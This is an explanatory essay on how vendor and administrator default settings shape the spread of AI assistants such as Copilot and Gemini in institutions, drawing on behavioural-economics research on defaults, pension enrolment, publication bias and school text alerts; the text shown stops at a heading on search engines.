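# Default settings and the spread of AI through institutions

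## What is a default setting, and who sets it when an institution gets AI?

A default setting is the option that takes effect if nobody chooses otherwise. Office software has hundreds of them, most of them minor, such as the font, the paper size and the interval between automatic saves. Vendors now add AI features to the programs that firms, schools and government offices already use, and each feature must start either on or off. Whoever makes that choice may affect how many staff use AI, how much they rely on it and, according to one argument about the long run, how much control people keep over their institutions. The size of these effects is unsettled.

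One example comes from the summer of 2026. Microsoft (2025) told business customers that the Microsoft 365 Copilot app, an entry point to its AI assistant Copilot, would install automatically on Windows computers that already had the company's desktop office programs, "unless administrators opt out". Microsoft first posted the notice in September 2025 and last revised it in June 2026. The installation requires no action from the person using the computer. Customers in the European Economic Area (the EU with Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) do not get the automatic installation.

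Such notices go to the administrator, the person who controls software settings for a whole organisation. For one week of February 2026, cloudscout.one's *2026 CW 06 Microsoft 365 Message Center changes* (2026) listed thirty new notices and thirty changed ones, or twelve for each working day. Jain (2026), writing for a company that sells help with managing these notices, put the total for large organisations at more than 2,500 a year. Administrators also have less time to react, because the notices have included launch-day announcements instead of early notifications since April 2026, according to Microsoft's *What's new in Message center*.

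Suppose the administrator, who has a dozen other notices to read that day, does nothing. Over the following weeks, the Copilot app appears in the Start menu of every eligible computer. Staff now have a new AI app because the administrator did not act, and nobody in the organisation has decided whether to adopt one. The change is limited, since the app does not activate Copilot's paid features unless the organisation already holds licences, according to Collab365's *Microsoft will auto-install Copilot app on business PCs again from June*.

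### Opt-in, opt-out and no way out

The installation is opt-out, which means the feature is on until someone turns it off, while an opt-in feature is off until someone turns it on. A vendor can also set no default and require an active choice, where people must pick an option before they can continue. For example, a window might stay open until the user clicks yes or no. Everyone then has to decide, including people who have no view and would rather get on with their work.

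Opting out of a default takes time, effort, knowledge or permission, which together make up the opt-out cost. To stop the Copilot app from installing, an administrator has to sign in to the right control panel, go through several menus and clear a check box. Microsoft warns customers not to confuse this control panel with another that has nearly the same name. The process takes minutes for someone who knows the steps, but finding out that the check box exists is probably harder. An employee without administrator rights cannot reach it, however much time they have.

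A vendor bundles an AI feature when it includes the feature in a product the customer already has. In January 2025, for example, Google raised the price of Workspace, its office suite, and included its Gemini AI features, as 9to5Google reported. Bundling often comes with an opt-out default, but the two are separate. A vendor could bundle a feature and ship it switched off, or sell it separately and have it switched on from the start for everyone who pays. When a feature is both bundled and on by default, an institution can acquire AI without deciding to buy it or switch it on.

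A feature is a default only if somebody in the organisation can choose otherwise; if nobody can, it is a mandate. Some Workspace administrators seem to have been in that position in early 2025, when 9to5Google found that they had no evident way to turn Gemini off. Copilot Chat, the assistant's chat window, is a later case. In September 2026, Asböck (2026) reported in *Disabling Copilot Chat and Work IQ Chat*, a blog post for administrators, that Microsoft now let them disable it for all users. Asböck added that its earlier activation "without explicit control" had come up in the Swiss Parliament.

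The distinction between a default and a fixed feature matters when interpreting evidence. If 95% of people keep a setting they could have changed, either they are content with it or the effort of opting out has put them off, and a researcher can try to find out which. That question doesn't arise for a feature with no off switch, because everyone has to keep it.

Many controls turn AI off only partly or under certain conditions, so the effect of each one needs checking. A Windows policy from April 2026 lets administrators remove one of Microsoft's two Copilot apps, but only if, according to itelio's *New IT admin policy*, the device also has the other Copilot app, the user did not install the unwanted one personally, and nobody has launched it in the past 28 days. Google explains that when a customer's administrator turns Gemini off in Drive, the file store, a user in Gmail can still ask Gemini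 about a file in Drive.

### Four levels at which someone sets the default

The vendor sets the first defaults, because software has to ship in some state. These defaults can vary by region. Google turns a group of Workspace "smart features" off by default for organisations based in the European Economic Area, Japan, Switzerland and the UK, and on by default for all others. The vendor can also influence the choices administrators make later. Microsoft recommends ten settings to administrators that it says "improve adoption, satisfaction, and retention", including pinning the Copilot app to the Windows taskbar.

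Next, the administrator keeps the vendor's setting or changes it for everyone at once. An omission at this step affects the most people. At an insurance firm Jain describes, which has 50,000 users, one unread notice could decide the setting for all of them. The administrator can also turn AI features off. In February 2026, according to The Next Web's *The European Parliament pulls back AI from its own devices* (2026), the Parliament disabled built-in AI features on the work devices of its members and staff after its IT department concluded that it could not guarantee the safety of some of those features.

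Employees come third, and can keep or change the setting for themselves if the administrator allows it. Under the deployment rules that Microsoft published before the June installation, the Copilot app installs automatically only once, so an employee who uninstalls it does not get it back unless they ask for it. Sometimes one employee decides for others. Endicott (2026), in *Teams now lets organizers easily shut down Copilot, Facilitator, and Recap*, described controls that let the organiser of a video meeting turn off its AI tools, given the right licence. The organiser's setting applies to everyone in the meeting, even if the organiser never changed the default.

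The last group is the public, meaning the applicants, patients, pupils or customers who receive what the institution produces. Netzwoche's *Wie KI die Bundesverwaltung effizienter machen soll* (2026), for example, reported that the Swiss government wants to automate more of its case reviews in the coming years. A person whose case is reviewed this way presumably can't turn the automation off. They may be able to appeal or to vote in the next election, but these influence the institution much more slowly than changing a setting would.

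Because the levels are stacked, the same feature can be opt-out for an administrator and compulsory for an employee. This happens when a vendor ships the feature switched on, only administrators can turn it off, and the administrator keeps that default.

Vendors differ in how much they let administrators fix. Microsoft offers administrators a policy on whether Cowork, a part of Copilot that can carry out tasks, may take actions on a user's behalf. If the administrator enables or disables the policy, employees cannot change that setting, though those who cannot switch off Cowork's powers can presumably still decline to give it any work. If the administrator leaves the policy alone, each employee decides. An administrator's inaction therefore does not always impose something on staff, and here it leaves them with more choice. Google lets administrators set a default for its smart features,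 which users may override.

The phrase "on by default" therefore means little unless one specifies for whom. Most of what psychologists and economists know about defaults concerns individuals deciding about their own money or data. An administrator decides about other people's work, as part of a job, and may be held accountable for the result. Whether findings about individuals also apply to administrators is an empirical question.

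### Availability, use, reliance and delegation

People who write about AI adoption often conflate availability, use, reliance and delegation. Availability is the share of people for whom a feature is switched on. Use is the share of people who work with an available feature in a given period. Reliance means letting an AI output shape a decision or a piece of work. Delegation means letting an AI system act or decide, instead of advising a person who does.

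A default directly changes only availability, the share of staff who have a feature turned on. Use, the share of those people who work with the feature in a given month, does not automatically follow. In a hypothetical organisation with 1,000 staff, an assistant is opt-in. A hundred people turn it on and 80 of them work with it in a month, so availability is 10% and use is 80%. The organisation then makes the assistant opt-out. Fifty people turn it off, and 285 of the remaining 950 work with it in a month. Availability has risen more than ninefold, to 95%, while the number of users has risen about three and a half times and use has fallen to 30%.

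People who turn on an AI tool themselves tend to be those who already want it, and an opt-out default adds everyone else. The opt-out group is therefore likely to be less enthusiastic on average. Only data from real workplaces can show how big the gap is, but multiplying the opt-in group's enthusiasm by the opt-out group's size will overestimate the effect of the default, perhaps by a lot.

People can also use AI when their institution has provided none. In *Welche Sprachmodelle stecken hinter der neuen "KI" für das Bundesparlament?*, Fichter (2026) wrote that she had heard of members of the lower house of the Swiss Parliament uploading confidential committee papers to ChatGPT and Claude. The parliamentary services told Fichter that they set no rules on this because members are free to decide how they exercise their mandate. In September 2026 the Parliament approved a pilot of its own assistant,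 to last roughly a year. The stories are hearsay, but they point to a real risk that switching AI off in official software will move some of its use to places the organisation cannot see.

The usual data show whether people use AI, but not whether they go on to rely on it. Microsoft's activity reports for administrators count the prompts people submit to Copilot and the days they are active. A prompt counts once whether the resulting paragraph went straight into a contract or the employee read it, disliked it and deleted it. To observe reliance, a researcher has to compare the AI's output with what the person then did.

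Overreliance, which means accepting AI errors that the person could have caught, is even harder to observe, because the researcher must also know which outputs were wrong and whether the person could have noticed. Reliance is not always a fault, since someone who relies on a correct translation may save an hour of work.

Delegation differs in kind from the rest. An employee who accepts every draft the assistant writes relies on it heavily, but still presses "send" and could stop. Once the system sends the messages itself, the employee loses that chance to stop unless somebody has built in another. A separate permission for taking actions, such as the one for Cowork, should therefore be considered separately, because a high rate of use does not show that anyone has granted it. Low use does not show that little has been delegated, either. An agency's management could, in a single decision,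 hand a whole queue of applications to an AI system while hardly any of its staff ever open a chat window. That kind of delegation might have nothing to do with a default in office software.

### Gradual disempowerment

The largest question about these settings is whether they could contribute to gradual disempowerment. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, use the term for a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them, which could happen without any AI system seizing power. They argue that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions cannot run without human labour and thought. In their view, both kinds of influence weaken as AI takes over the labour and thought, and the loss could become effectively irreversible. *Why do we need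 social singularity?* (2026) critiques two gradual scenarios, including this one, focusing on their mechanisms. Defaults would matter to the argument if they changed how fast institutions hand work and decisions to AI, or how often they do so without anyone having decided to. To link an unread notice to this outcome, one would have to show that availability led to use, use to reliance and reliance to delegation, and that Kulveit and colleagues are right about the effects of widespread delegation.

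## Why do people keep the option they are given, and for how long?

People often leave a setting as they found it. Psychologists and economists have proposed several reasons, and more than one can apply to the same person. Much of their evidence comes from the 401(k), a retirement account that many American employers offer. Employees pay in a share of their salary, and the employer often adds a matching sum. A new employee who does nothing saves nothing in an opt-in plan, but under automatic enrolment, which is opt-out, saves a percentage of pay set by the employer, usually between 3% and 6%.

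### Effort, inattention and postponement

Keeping a default saves the effort of changing it. In *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 25 years of their own research. In one trial at two large employers, staff outside the pension plan received a simpler form for joining it. They could tick one box to accept a preselected savings rate and mix of investments instead of choosing their own. Within three months, between 10% and 20% more of them had joined. The form reduced both thinking and paperwork, so the trial does not show how much the paperwork alone mattered.

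Whoever sets a default can also make it harder to leave. Chileans could once decline to be organ donors by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards. The government later required a notarised statement instead, according to *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019).

People may also keep a default because they don't notice they have a choice. Some 401(k) plans raise each employee's contribution by one percentage point of pay a year unless the employee opts out, which economists call default auto-escalation. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) found in *Smaller than We Thought?* that on average 43% of employees at 21 firms accepted the first increase, compared with 63% in plans administered by the investment company Vanguard. They suggest that the date of the increase may have been more noticeable to employees at the 21 firms. If so,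 more people opted out when they could see the increase coming, but nobody tested this directly. Inattention is also an obvious possible explanation when an administrator who receives a dozen notices a day keeps a default.

Others notice the choice and intend to make it, but put it off. In a 2001 survey that Beshears and colleagues describe, 68% of employees at a large American firm felt they were saving too little and 24% planned to save more soon, but only 3% did. A deadline helps to distinguish people who are postponing a decision from people who are content with things as they are. One large employer used an "active choice" plan, which required new staff to state a savings rate by a deadline, before it changed to an opt-in plan. Three months after joining, staff under active choice had a participation rate 28 percentage points higher than staff under the opt-in plan, who took two and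 a half years to reach the same level. If the non-savers had simply not wanted to save, a deadline would have brought in few of them. But the deadline also made everyone look at the form, so part of the difference may come from inattention.

### Recommendation and reference point

A new employee who has no idea how much to save may take the employer's default rate of 3% as advice, assuming that someone in the personnel department thought about it and that most colleagues save at the same rate. When people read a default as a recommendation, its effect should depend on whether they trust whoever set it. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite an experiment in which defaults had less influence on people who distrusted whoever set them.

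Staff seldom know who chose the default setting for an AI feature. An employee who finds an assistant switched on may assume that the employer has examined and approved it, and so leave it on, even if the vendor chose the setting and the administrator never saw the notice.

A default can also become the reference point from which people judge alternatives. People tend to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. If two employees have identical incomes and plans, but one starts out saving 6% of pay and the other 3%, moving to 3% would give the first more take-home pay but less savings, and moving to 6% would do the reverse for the second. If both give more weight to what they would lose, both keep the rate they started with.

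In an experiment by Moshinsky and Bar-Hillel, which Jachimowicz and colleagues also cite, people liked a policy more when the researchers had arbitrarily labelled it the status quo. Effort cannot explain this result. *The golden halo of defaults in simple choices* compared mathematical models of how people choose between two options, and the best account was likewise one in which people valued an option more because it was the default, instead of one in which they took a mental short cut. The added value led people to choose more treats when the treat was the default, but it had little effect when the default was merely useful or clashed with a goal the person already had.

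### The cost of learning enough to choose

People can stay in a pension plan for years even when leaving takes only one form. Choi and colleagues describe a model by the economist Taha Choukhmane that reproduces the behaviour of American workers with a switching cost of $250 and assumptions about job changes and employers' contributions. Few people would pay that much to avoid a form. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2020) argue in *Rethinking Nudge* that learning enough to choose is usually a larger burden than making the switch.

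Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar distinguish the mechanical cost of opting out, such as ticking a box, from the information cost, which is the effort of finding out which option suits you. For a pension, that means projecting your income over a lifetime and guessing what you will need in old age. A person can avoid the information cost and still opt out, so Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar disagree with the many writers on defaults who treat it as one more kind of effort that keeps people where they are. They call a default slippery when people leave it without knowing whether they should.

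An example from their paper shows how this happens. A rule can offer people Low or High protection. Low is worth 0 to everyone. For 40% of people, High is worth 20. For the other 60%, it is worth −10, perhaps because it raises the price of something they buy. The act of opting out reduces a person's payoff by 1. People know these proportions, but finding out which group they belong to also reduces their payoff.

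Without that knowledge, High is worth 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 2 on average, so if Low is the default, a person can expect to gain 2 − 1 = 1 by leaving it. A person who finds out first will leave only if High suits them, and can expect to gain 0.4 × (20 − 1) = 7.6. The information is worth 7.6 − 1 = 6.6. If it costs more than that, nobody investigates and everyone opts out, including the 60% who were better off with Low.

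Now suppose High is the default. Uninformed people keep it, since they expect it to be worth 2. Those who investigate will opt out if High does not suit them, which gives an expected value of 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−1) = 7.4, so the information is worth only 5.4. If investigating lowers their payoff by 6, people will do it under the Low default but not under the High one, so the default affects how much people find out as well as what they choose.

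Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar cite bank overdrafts as evidence of slippery defaults, which many people leave. In 2010 the US Federal Reserve made having no "overdraft protection" the default for bank customers. This service let a debit card payment go through on an empty account for a hefty fee. Among customers who overdrew often, the group the rule was most concerned with, 45% opted out of the new default. About 60% of employees also left the old 401(k) default of saving nothing, and a similar share left the common default of saving 3% of pay. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar consider most of these decisions uninformed, but they infer this from how much a person would need to know and do not measure what people knew. The banks also earned the overdraft fees, so they had a reason to persuade customers to opt back into the service.

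In an experiment in Afghanistan, by contrast, employees who received a financial consultation became much more likely to leave the default savings rate, so the effort of working out a better rate had apparently been keeping them there. The two results are compatible, because when learning is hard, people fall back on what they already believe, which may lead them to keep the default or to leave it.

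The same reasoning would apply to an administrator who can clear a check box in minutes but would need weeks to learn what an AI assistant does with the organisation's files. The administrator will leave the assistant on if they believe such tools are mostly useful and turn it off if they believe they are mostly dangerous, possibly with little investigation either way. The European Parliament may have been opting out under uncertainty when it disabled AI features whose safety its IT department could not guarantee.

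### How large the effect is

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled all the studies they could find, up to May 2017, that compared an opt-out version of a choice with an opt-in version. The 58 datasets covered 73,675 people, with samples ranging from 51 to 41,952. On average, the opt-out version moved choices towards the preselected option by d = 0.68 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.83), where d is the difference between the two groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary.

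That is a large effect for a nudge, meaning a change in how a choice is presented that leaves every option open and hardly alters the incentives. For comparison, Jachimowicz and colleagues cite average effects of 0.23 for nudges towards healthy eating and 0.32 for reports that tell households how their energy use compares with others'.

To convert standard deviations into the share of people who end up with a feature, suppose that people's inclination towards it follows a bell curve and that everyone above a certain threshold ends up with it. An opt-out default shifts the whole curve by 0.68 standard deviations. If this shift is centred on 50%, the share of people with the feature rises from 37% to 63%, or by about 27 percentage points. If only 5% of people would have opted in, the same shift raises the share to about 17%, a gain of only 12 points, because most people were too far below the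 threshold for the shift to carry them over it.

These figures assume a bell curve. For yes-or-no choices, Jachimowicz and colleagues calculated d with a different formula, the arcsine transformation, which makes a shift of 0.68 worth about 33 percentage points around the middle of the scale and about 24 from a base of 5%. Both methods give a smaller gain from a low base, but neither should be expected to predict its exact size. The 38 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes showed an average difference of 27 points. *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, an article for general readers in Behavioral Scientist by members of the same team, reports this as "27 percent more often", but the figure is in percentage points.

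The results also vary widely around the average. Of the 58 results, 46 were positive and statistically significant, ten were not significant and two were negative. In the two negative results, fewer people ended up with the option when it was preselected. Only about 2% of the variation between results comes from chance in who took part, and the rest comes from real differences between the studies. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, 2021) compares this finding with a claim from earlier research that default effects are "both powerful and law-like". The effects are powerful on average, but they have too many exceptions to be law-like.

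Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults had more influence on consumer purchases and less on environmental choices, though the environmental finding was less certain. In their article for Behavioral Scientist, they suggest that the difference comes from how much people care. Few people have strong feelings about their search engine, but many do about the environment, and they disagree with one another. A later review, *Emotion Beyond Bias*, likewise reports that a nudge's success depends on whether the person already wanted the option. If so, a default should have more influence on staff who are indifferent to an AI assistant than on staff with firm views about AI.

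A second meta-analysis, *The Nudging Effect of Default Options* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2021), found a similar pattern across subject areas, with larger effects for decisions about money than for those about health or the environment. It also found larger effects in Western cultures than in Eastern ones, so an American result may not hold in offices everywhere.

To study why some defaults are stronger than others, Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained coders rate how likely each study's design was to make the default seem like a recommendation, look like the status quo, or be easier to keep than to change. Defaults were stronger when they seemed like a recommendation, by about 0.3 standard deviations for each point on a scale from 0 to 2. Looking like the status quo had a similar effect, although this result weakened under another statistical method. Ease made no detectable difference.

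Effort may still matter. As Jachimowicz and colleagues point out, the experiments hardly varied how hard it was to opt out, so they could not have detected much of an effect. Outside the laboratory, opting out can require anything from ticking a box to visiting a notary. The coders were also guessing what participants were thinking. Even with all these factors included, the analysis left most of the variation between studies unexplained.

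These studies are evidence about whether an AI feature will stay available, not whether people will use it. Their participants also chose for themselves, so the average of 0.68 does not show how an administrator will choose for others.

### Does publication bias explain the effect away?

Researchers may not submit disappointing results, and journals may reject them, so an average of published studies can exaggerate the size of an effect. Economists and psychologists have been arguing about how badly this affects research on nudges. The dispute intensified after Mertens and colleagues published a large meta-analysis of many kinds of nudge, which found an average effect of d = 0.43.

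Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data by combining several statistical models of selective publication. The average effect fell to 0.04 (interval 0.00 to 0.14). Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three other corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08. Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, describes a later synthesis of 14 meta-analyses and more than 1,600 studies that again found an average effect indistinguishable from zero after correction.

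Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* disputes these corrections, arguing that the method Maier and colleagues used can pull an estimate towards zero twice, through its assumptions about how large effects tend to be and through the weight it gives to the possibility of no effect. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) adds that an average over very different interventions does not give the effect of any one of them. An average near zero could include some nudges that work well and many that do nothing.

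One way to avoid this problem is to examine complete sets of trials, including unpublished ones. DellaVigna and Linos (2020), in *RCTs to Scale*, obtained the complete records of two American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for government agencies. Across 126 randomised trials with more than 23 million people, the average nudge raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in 26 trials from academic journals. The typical group that received a nudge had 484 people in the journal trials and about 10,000 in the nudge-unit trials, and small trials more often show large effects by chance, which journals can then select. In the later published version, DellaVigna and Linos attributed about 70% of the gap to selective publication, which the small samples made worse.

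Little of this evidence concerns defaults directly. DellaVigna and Linos excluded default changes, which the nudge units had tried in only one trial, so the figure of 1.4 points applies to letters, reminders and similar interventions. Maier and colleagues reported defaults only as part of a group of "structure" interventions. After correction, this group's average effect fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.43, and the data supported an effect and no effect about equally well. When they used only the most precise result from each study, the estimate was 0.23 and the data favoured an effect by about three to one. It is therefore unclear whether the group as a whole has an effect, and even less clear for defaults, which may be stronger than the rest of the group.

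Szaszi and colleagues were generally sceptical but made an exception for defaults. DellaVigna and Linos also wrote that defaults tend to have larger effects. Both papers cite the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues for this, so their agreement adds no independent evidence.

Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for publication bias using trim and fill, a technique that adds studies that seem to be missing from the pattern of results. It added eight, and the average rose from 0.68 to 0.80, which suggests that the missing studies had found large effects. When Szaszi and colleagues used the same technique as one of their corrections for nudges in general, it reduced the average to 0.08. This is some reason to think that research on defaults has a different problem, or a smaller one. Jachimowicz and colleagues warn against relying on their check, because such tests can mislead when studies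 differ as much as these do.

The average of 0.68 could therefore be too high, and nobody has established by how much. But selective publication is unlikely to have produced the whole effect, because the best-known results come from payroll records and are far too large to be flukes.

### From enrolment to savings

The most famous of these results comes from Madrian and Shea's 2001 study of a large American company that had introduced automatic enrolment in its 401(k). According to Beshears and colleagues, participation among staff with three to fifteen months' service rose from 37% to 86%. If inclination to save follows a bell curve, that is a shift of about 1.4 standard deviations, twice the average in the meta-analysis. Nearly two-thirds of the automatically enrolled staff had changed neither their savings rate nor their investments.

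In records from other large employers, participation six months after people were hired was 50 to 67 percentage points higher under automatic enrolment than under opt-in. After 36 months the gap was 31 to 34 points. It had narrowed because people kept joining the opt-in plans, while automatic enrolment had already brought in nearly everyone. About a third of the workforce was still saving only because of the default, a large share, but much smaller than the six-month gap suggested.

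Participation in a pension plan is also only a means of providing money in old age. Choi and colleagues, some of whom had done the early research, set out to measure how much of that money the default produced. They used records from nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, auto-escalation or both between 2003 and 2011. Each change applied only to new staff, so they could compare 62,430 people who joined in the year after the change with 55,937 who joined in the year before.

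For each employee, they calculated the constant savings rate that would have produced the same balance by the time the employee left the firm, assuming that investments returned 5% a year. The average of these rates describes a steady state in which everyone who leaves a firm joins another with the same plan and behaves the same way again. They then repeated the calculation several times, each time accounting for more of people's later behaviour.

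| Extra saving, as % of income | Automatic enrolment (four firms) | Auto-escalation, added to existing automatic enrolment (two firms) | Both at once (three firms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projecting the first year forward | 2.20 | 0.82 | 3.12 |
| Using five years of behaviour | 1.84 | 0.66 | 2.41 |
| Also subtracting employer contributions lost by leaving early | 1.48 | 0.60 | 1.84 |
| Also subtracting withdrawals | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.81 |

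Automatic enrolment alone thus raised saving by about 0.6% of income in the long run, while a projection from the first year gives 2.2%. Choi and colleagues calculated the higher figure themselves, from the same four firms, to show what one would conclude by stopping after a year, as the early studies did.

Part of the fall comes from late joiners catching up, as staff in opt-in plans raised their contributions faster than staff who had started at a default rate. At one firm with a default of 5%, combined employee and employer contributions were 2.3% of pay higher under automatic enrolment when the deadline for opting out passed, but only 0.6% higher by the twelfth month. More people were still saving under automatic enrolment, but some who would have chosen a high rate had apparently settled for 5%.

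Many employees also made active choices over longer periods. At the firms that introduced only automatic enrolment, about half of those who stayed for five years changed their savings rate at least twice after their fourth month, whether or not the firm had enrolled them automatically.

Job changes reduced the effect further. Between 43% and 90% of new staff left within five years, depending on the firm. Most of the firms let employees keep all of the employer's matching contributions only after several years, so people who left early forfeited some or all of them. Automatic enrolment also doesn't seem to create a habit of saving. Choi and colleagues cite research by Choukhmane in which workers whose employer had enrolled them automatically were less likely than others to save in their next job if they had to opt in.

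Withdrawals accounted for more than half of the fall from 2.2% to 0.6%. When people left a firm, they took out 42% of the money in their accounts as cash instead of moving it to another pension. Employers could close accounts of less than $1,000 without asking, and almost all of that money left the pension system. Automatic enrolment had brought in people with little interest in saving, who tend to have small accounts.

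Opting out mattered most for auto-escalation. Earlier research found that 85% of employees accepted the annual contribution increases, but most of it measured acceptance before the first increase took effect. Choi and colleagues found that average acceptance fell from 43% at the first increase to 36% at the second and 29% at the third. At the two firms that added auto-escalation, replacing the assumed 85% with what employees actually did cut the first-year projection from 1.82% of income to 0.82%. Many of those who accepted would have raised their contributions anyway.

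People sometimes keep a default even when it begins to cost them more. In the UK, the minimum default pension contribution rose in stages from 2% of income to 8% without a significant increase in opting out. But workers also had a growing reason to stay, because the employer's contribution, which they forfeit by opting out, rose from 1% of income to 3% over the same period.

Borrowing offsets some of the remaining gain. Beshears and colleagues studied small British employers whose starting dates for automatic enrolment were set at random. Each month under the scheme added £32 to £38 to a worker's pension contributions and £7 to unsecured debt, so new borrowing matched about a fifth of the new saving.

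The estimate of 0.6% is uncertain, because only nine of the 86 policy changes that Choi and colleagues identified had suitable data, and results at the four firms with only automatic enrolment ranged from 0.1% to 1.4% of income. Even so, 0.6% equals 19% of the average savings rate among comparable staff who had to opt in. In *The Edlin factor strikes again*, the statistician Andrew Gelman called the remaining effect "still impressive". A correspondent replied that being wrong by a factor of four seemed pretty important. Both reactions are reasonable, since the default does increase saving, but anyone who planned for retirement using the first-year figures would be badly short of money.

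### A first-month gap is not a long-run gap

When a firm switches a default from off to on, the first-month increase in availability includes people who would have opted in a little later and people who will opt out once they have noticed the setting or tried the product. The long-run increase includes only people who would never have opted in and who never opt out.

Suppose an AI assistant is opt-out in one office and opt-in in another. In the first month, 95% of staff in the opt-out office have it, compared with 10% in the opt-in office. A vendor could truthfully report a difference of 85 percentage points. Three years later, 70% of staff in the opt-in office have turned it on because their colleagues recommended it, while the share in the opt-out office has slipped to 85%, leaving a difference of 15 points. These numbers are invented, but the 401(k) gap narrowed in the same way, mainly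 because opt-in staff caught up. In such a case, the default affects when people get the assistant much more than whether they get it.

The size of the fall in the savings data does not carry over to software. An employee who changes jobs may lose part of a pension, but the office they leave keeps its software settings and applies them to the next person. Software also has no close equivalent to cashing out an account. An AI default could therefore last longer than a savings default, or it could fade faster if the feature, unlike a pension, annoys people every day. To find out, researchers would have to follow staff under both settings for several years and record what they do with the feature as well as whether they have it.

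## What did defaults do to the take-up of earlier technologies?

Researchers have measured what happened when several technologies older than AI assistants switched from opt-in to opt-out, or from one default to another. The most informative cases are text-message alerts for parents, web search, and the software doctors use to write prescriptions. These resemble office AI more than a pension does because people go on to use the technology. The researchers also recorded much of that use.

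### Text-message alerts for parents

Twelve middle and high schools in Washington, DC texted parents about their children's schoolwork from January to June 2015. Software used teachers' electronic grade books to send each parent up to three messages a week: on Tuesday if the child had missed a class, on Thursday if homework was missing, and on Saturday if the child's average in a course was below 70%. Bergman, Lasky-Fink and Rogers (2020), in *Simplification and Defaults Affect Adoption and Impact of Technology*, used the scheme to test how much the method of enrolment matters. They randomly assigned all 6,976 students to four groups.

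The parents of 773 students received a text inviting them to turn on the alerts through a website, for which they needed login details from the school. This was the standard procedure. The parents of 825 students received the same invitation but could accept it by replying "START". The parents of 2,705 students had the alerts from the beginning, and received a text explaining that they could stop them by replying "STOP". The other 2,673 students were a control group. Their parents could also turn on the alerts through the website, but received no message about it.

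About a third of families had no valid mobile number, so Bergman and colleagues calculated take-up among the rest. Four of 526 parents (0.8%) joined through the website, 63 of 558 (11.3%) joined after the simpler invitation, and 1,697 of 1,790 (94.8%) kept the alerts when enrolled automatically. Replying with one word takes about as little effort as opting in can, so paperwork can hardly explain the remaining gap of more than 80 points. More likely, parents missed the text, put off answering it, or took automatic enrolment as a sign that the school thought the alerts worthwhile.

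Automatic enrolment also improved schoolwork. Students in that group averaged semester grades 0.05 to 0.06 points higher than the control group's 1.89, on a four-point scale. They each failed about 0.2 fewer courses than the control group's average of 2.4, or roughly one fewer for every four or five students. These averages include families the texts could not reach, so the effect on those who could be reached was presumably larger.

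Neither opt-in group showed a reliable improvement. The alerts may still have helped the parents who opted in, but Bergman and colleagues had deliberately kept these groups small, which made any benefit hard to detect. They calculated that with 20% take-up they would have needed nearly 80,000 students to detect a rise of 0.1 grade points. A school that offered the alerts in the standard way would have the same problem, and could easily conclude from its own figures that the alerts were useless.

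Unlike an automatic pension contribution, a text about missing homework changes nothing until a parent reads it and talks to the child. The experiment therefore shows that a default can affect behaviour that takes continued effort. However, the texts came to the parents' phones, so they did not have to look for the information.

The few parents who opted in were already more involved. All four who joined through the website had used the school's online portal before, compared with 40% of those who joined after the simpler invitation and 31% of those who were enrolled automatically and stayed. The children of parents who opted in also already had higher grades, though this difference could be due to chance. The alerts helped weaker students most. Automatic enrolment reduced failures by about 0.34 courses per student among those with below-median grades. The default therefore brought in less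 involved parents, including many of those with the most to gain.

After the school year, the district asked parents by text whether they wanted such a service the following year. About 16% said yes in both the automatic group and the simpler opt-in group, compared with 11% of those who had received the standard invitation. Bergman and colleagues conclude that parents came to value the alerts by using them. But the automatic and simpler opt-in groups were equally interested, even though 75% of parents in the first had received at least one alert, compared with 10% in the second. If use had created the demand, the automatic group should have been much more interested. Fatigue with texts from the school does not seem to explain the result, because the two groups answered an unrelated test message at about the same rate. The search experiment gives much better evidence of learning by use.

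### What school leaders expected

Bergman and colleagues also surveyed about 300 superintendents, principals and other education staff at two workshops and an executive course at Harvard, asking them to guess the results. The 130 who replied had 15 years' experience on average. Their guesses, which the table gives in round figures, were far off.

| How parents could get the alerts | Actual take-up | Average guess |
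|---|---|---|
| Turn them on through a website | 0.8% | about 40% |
| Reply "START" to a text | 11.3% | about 50% |
| Have them unless they reply "STOP" | 94.8% | about 66% |

The respondents ranked the enrolment methods correctly by take-up. But they expected take-up to be about 25 percentage points higher with automatic enrolment than with the standard procedure, when the real difference was 94. They also expected the alerts to raise grades by 0.05 points with the standard procedure and only 0.02 points more with automatic enrolment. After seeing the true results, they said they would pay $2.73 per student for the technology with automatic enrolment and $1.12 with the standard procedure. They did not actually have to pay, so these sums are only a rough guide to what a district would spend. Among respondents whose districts already had such alerts, 79% said that parents had to opt in.

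This is the best direct evidence that decision makers fail to foresee what a default will do. Someone who expects 40% of parents to join through a website has little reason to change the procedure. Similarly, an administrator who expects a third of staff to turn off an unwanted AI feature may see little harm in keeping the vendor's setting, when perhaps only one in twenty will turn it off. Overestimating take-up under opt-in and underestimating it under opt-out both make the choice of default seem less important than it is.

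More than half the people invited to take the survey did not answer, and some who did were unlikely to make such decisions, although senior leaders' guesses were no better than other people's. The actual figures come from one city, in schools where fewer than a third of parents had ever logged in to the portal. Opt-in take-up may be higher in the districts the respondents knew, which would make their guesses less wrong, but it would have to be about 50 times higher to reach 40%. The survey did not include software administrators, who may guess more accurately if they look at usage figures.

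### Search engines

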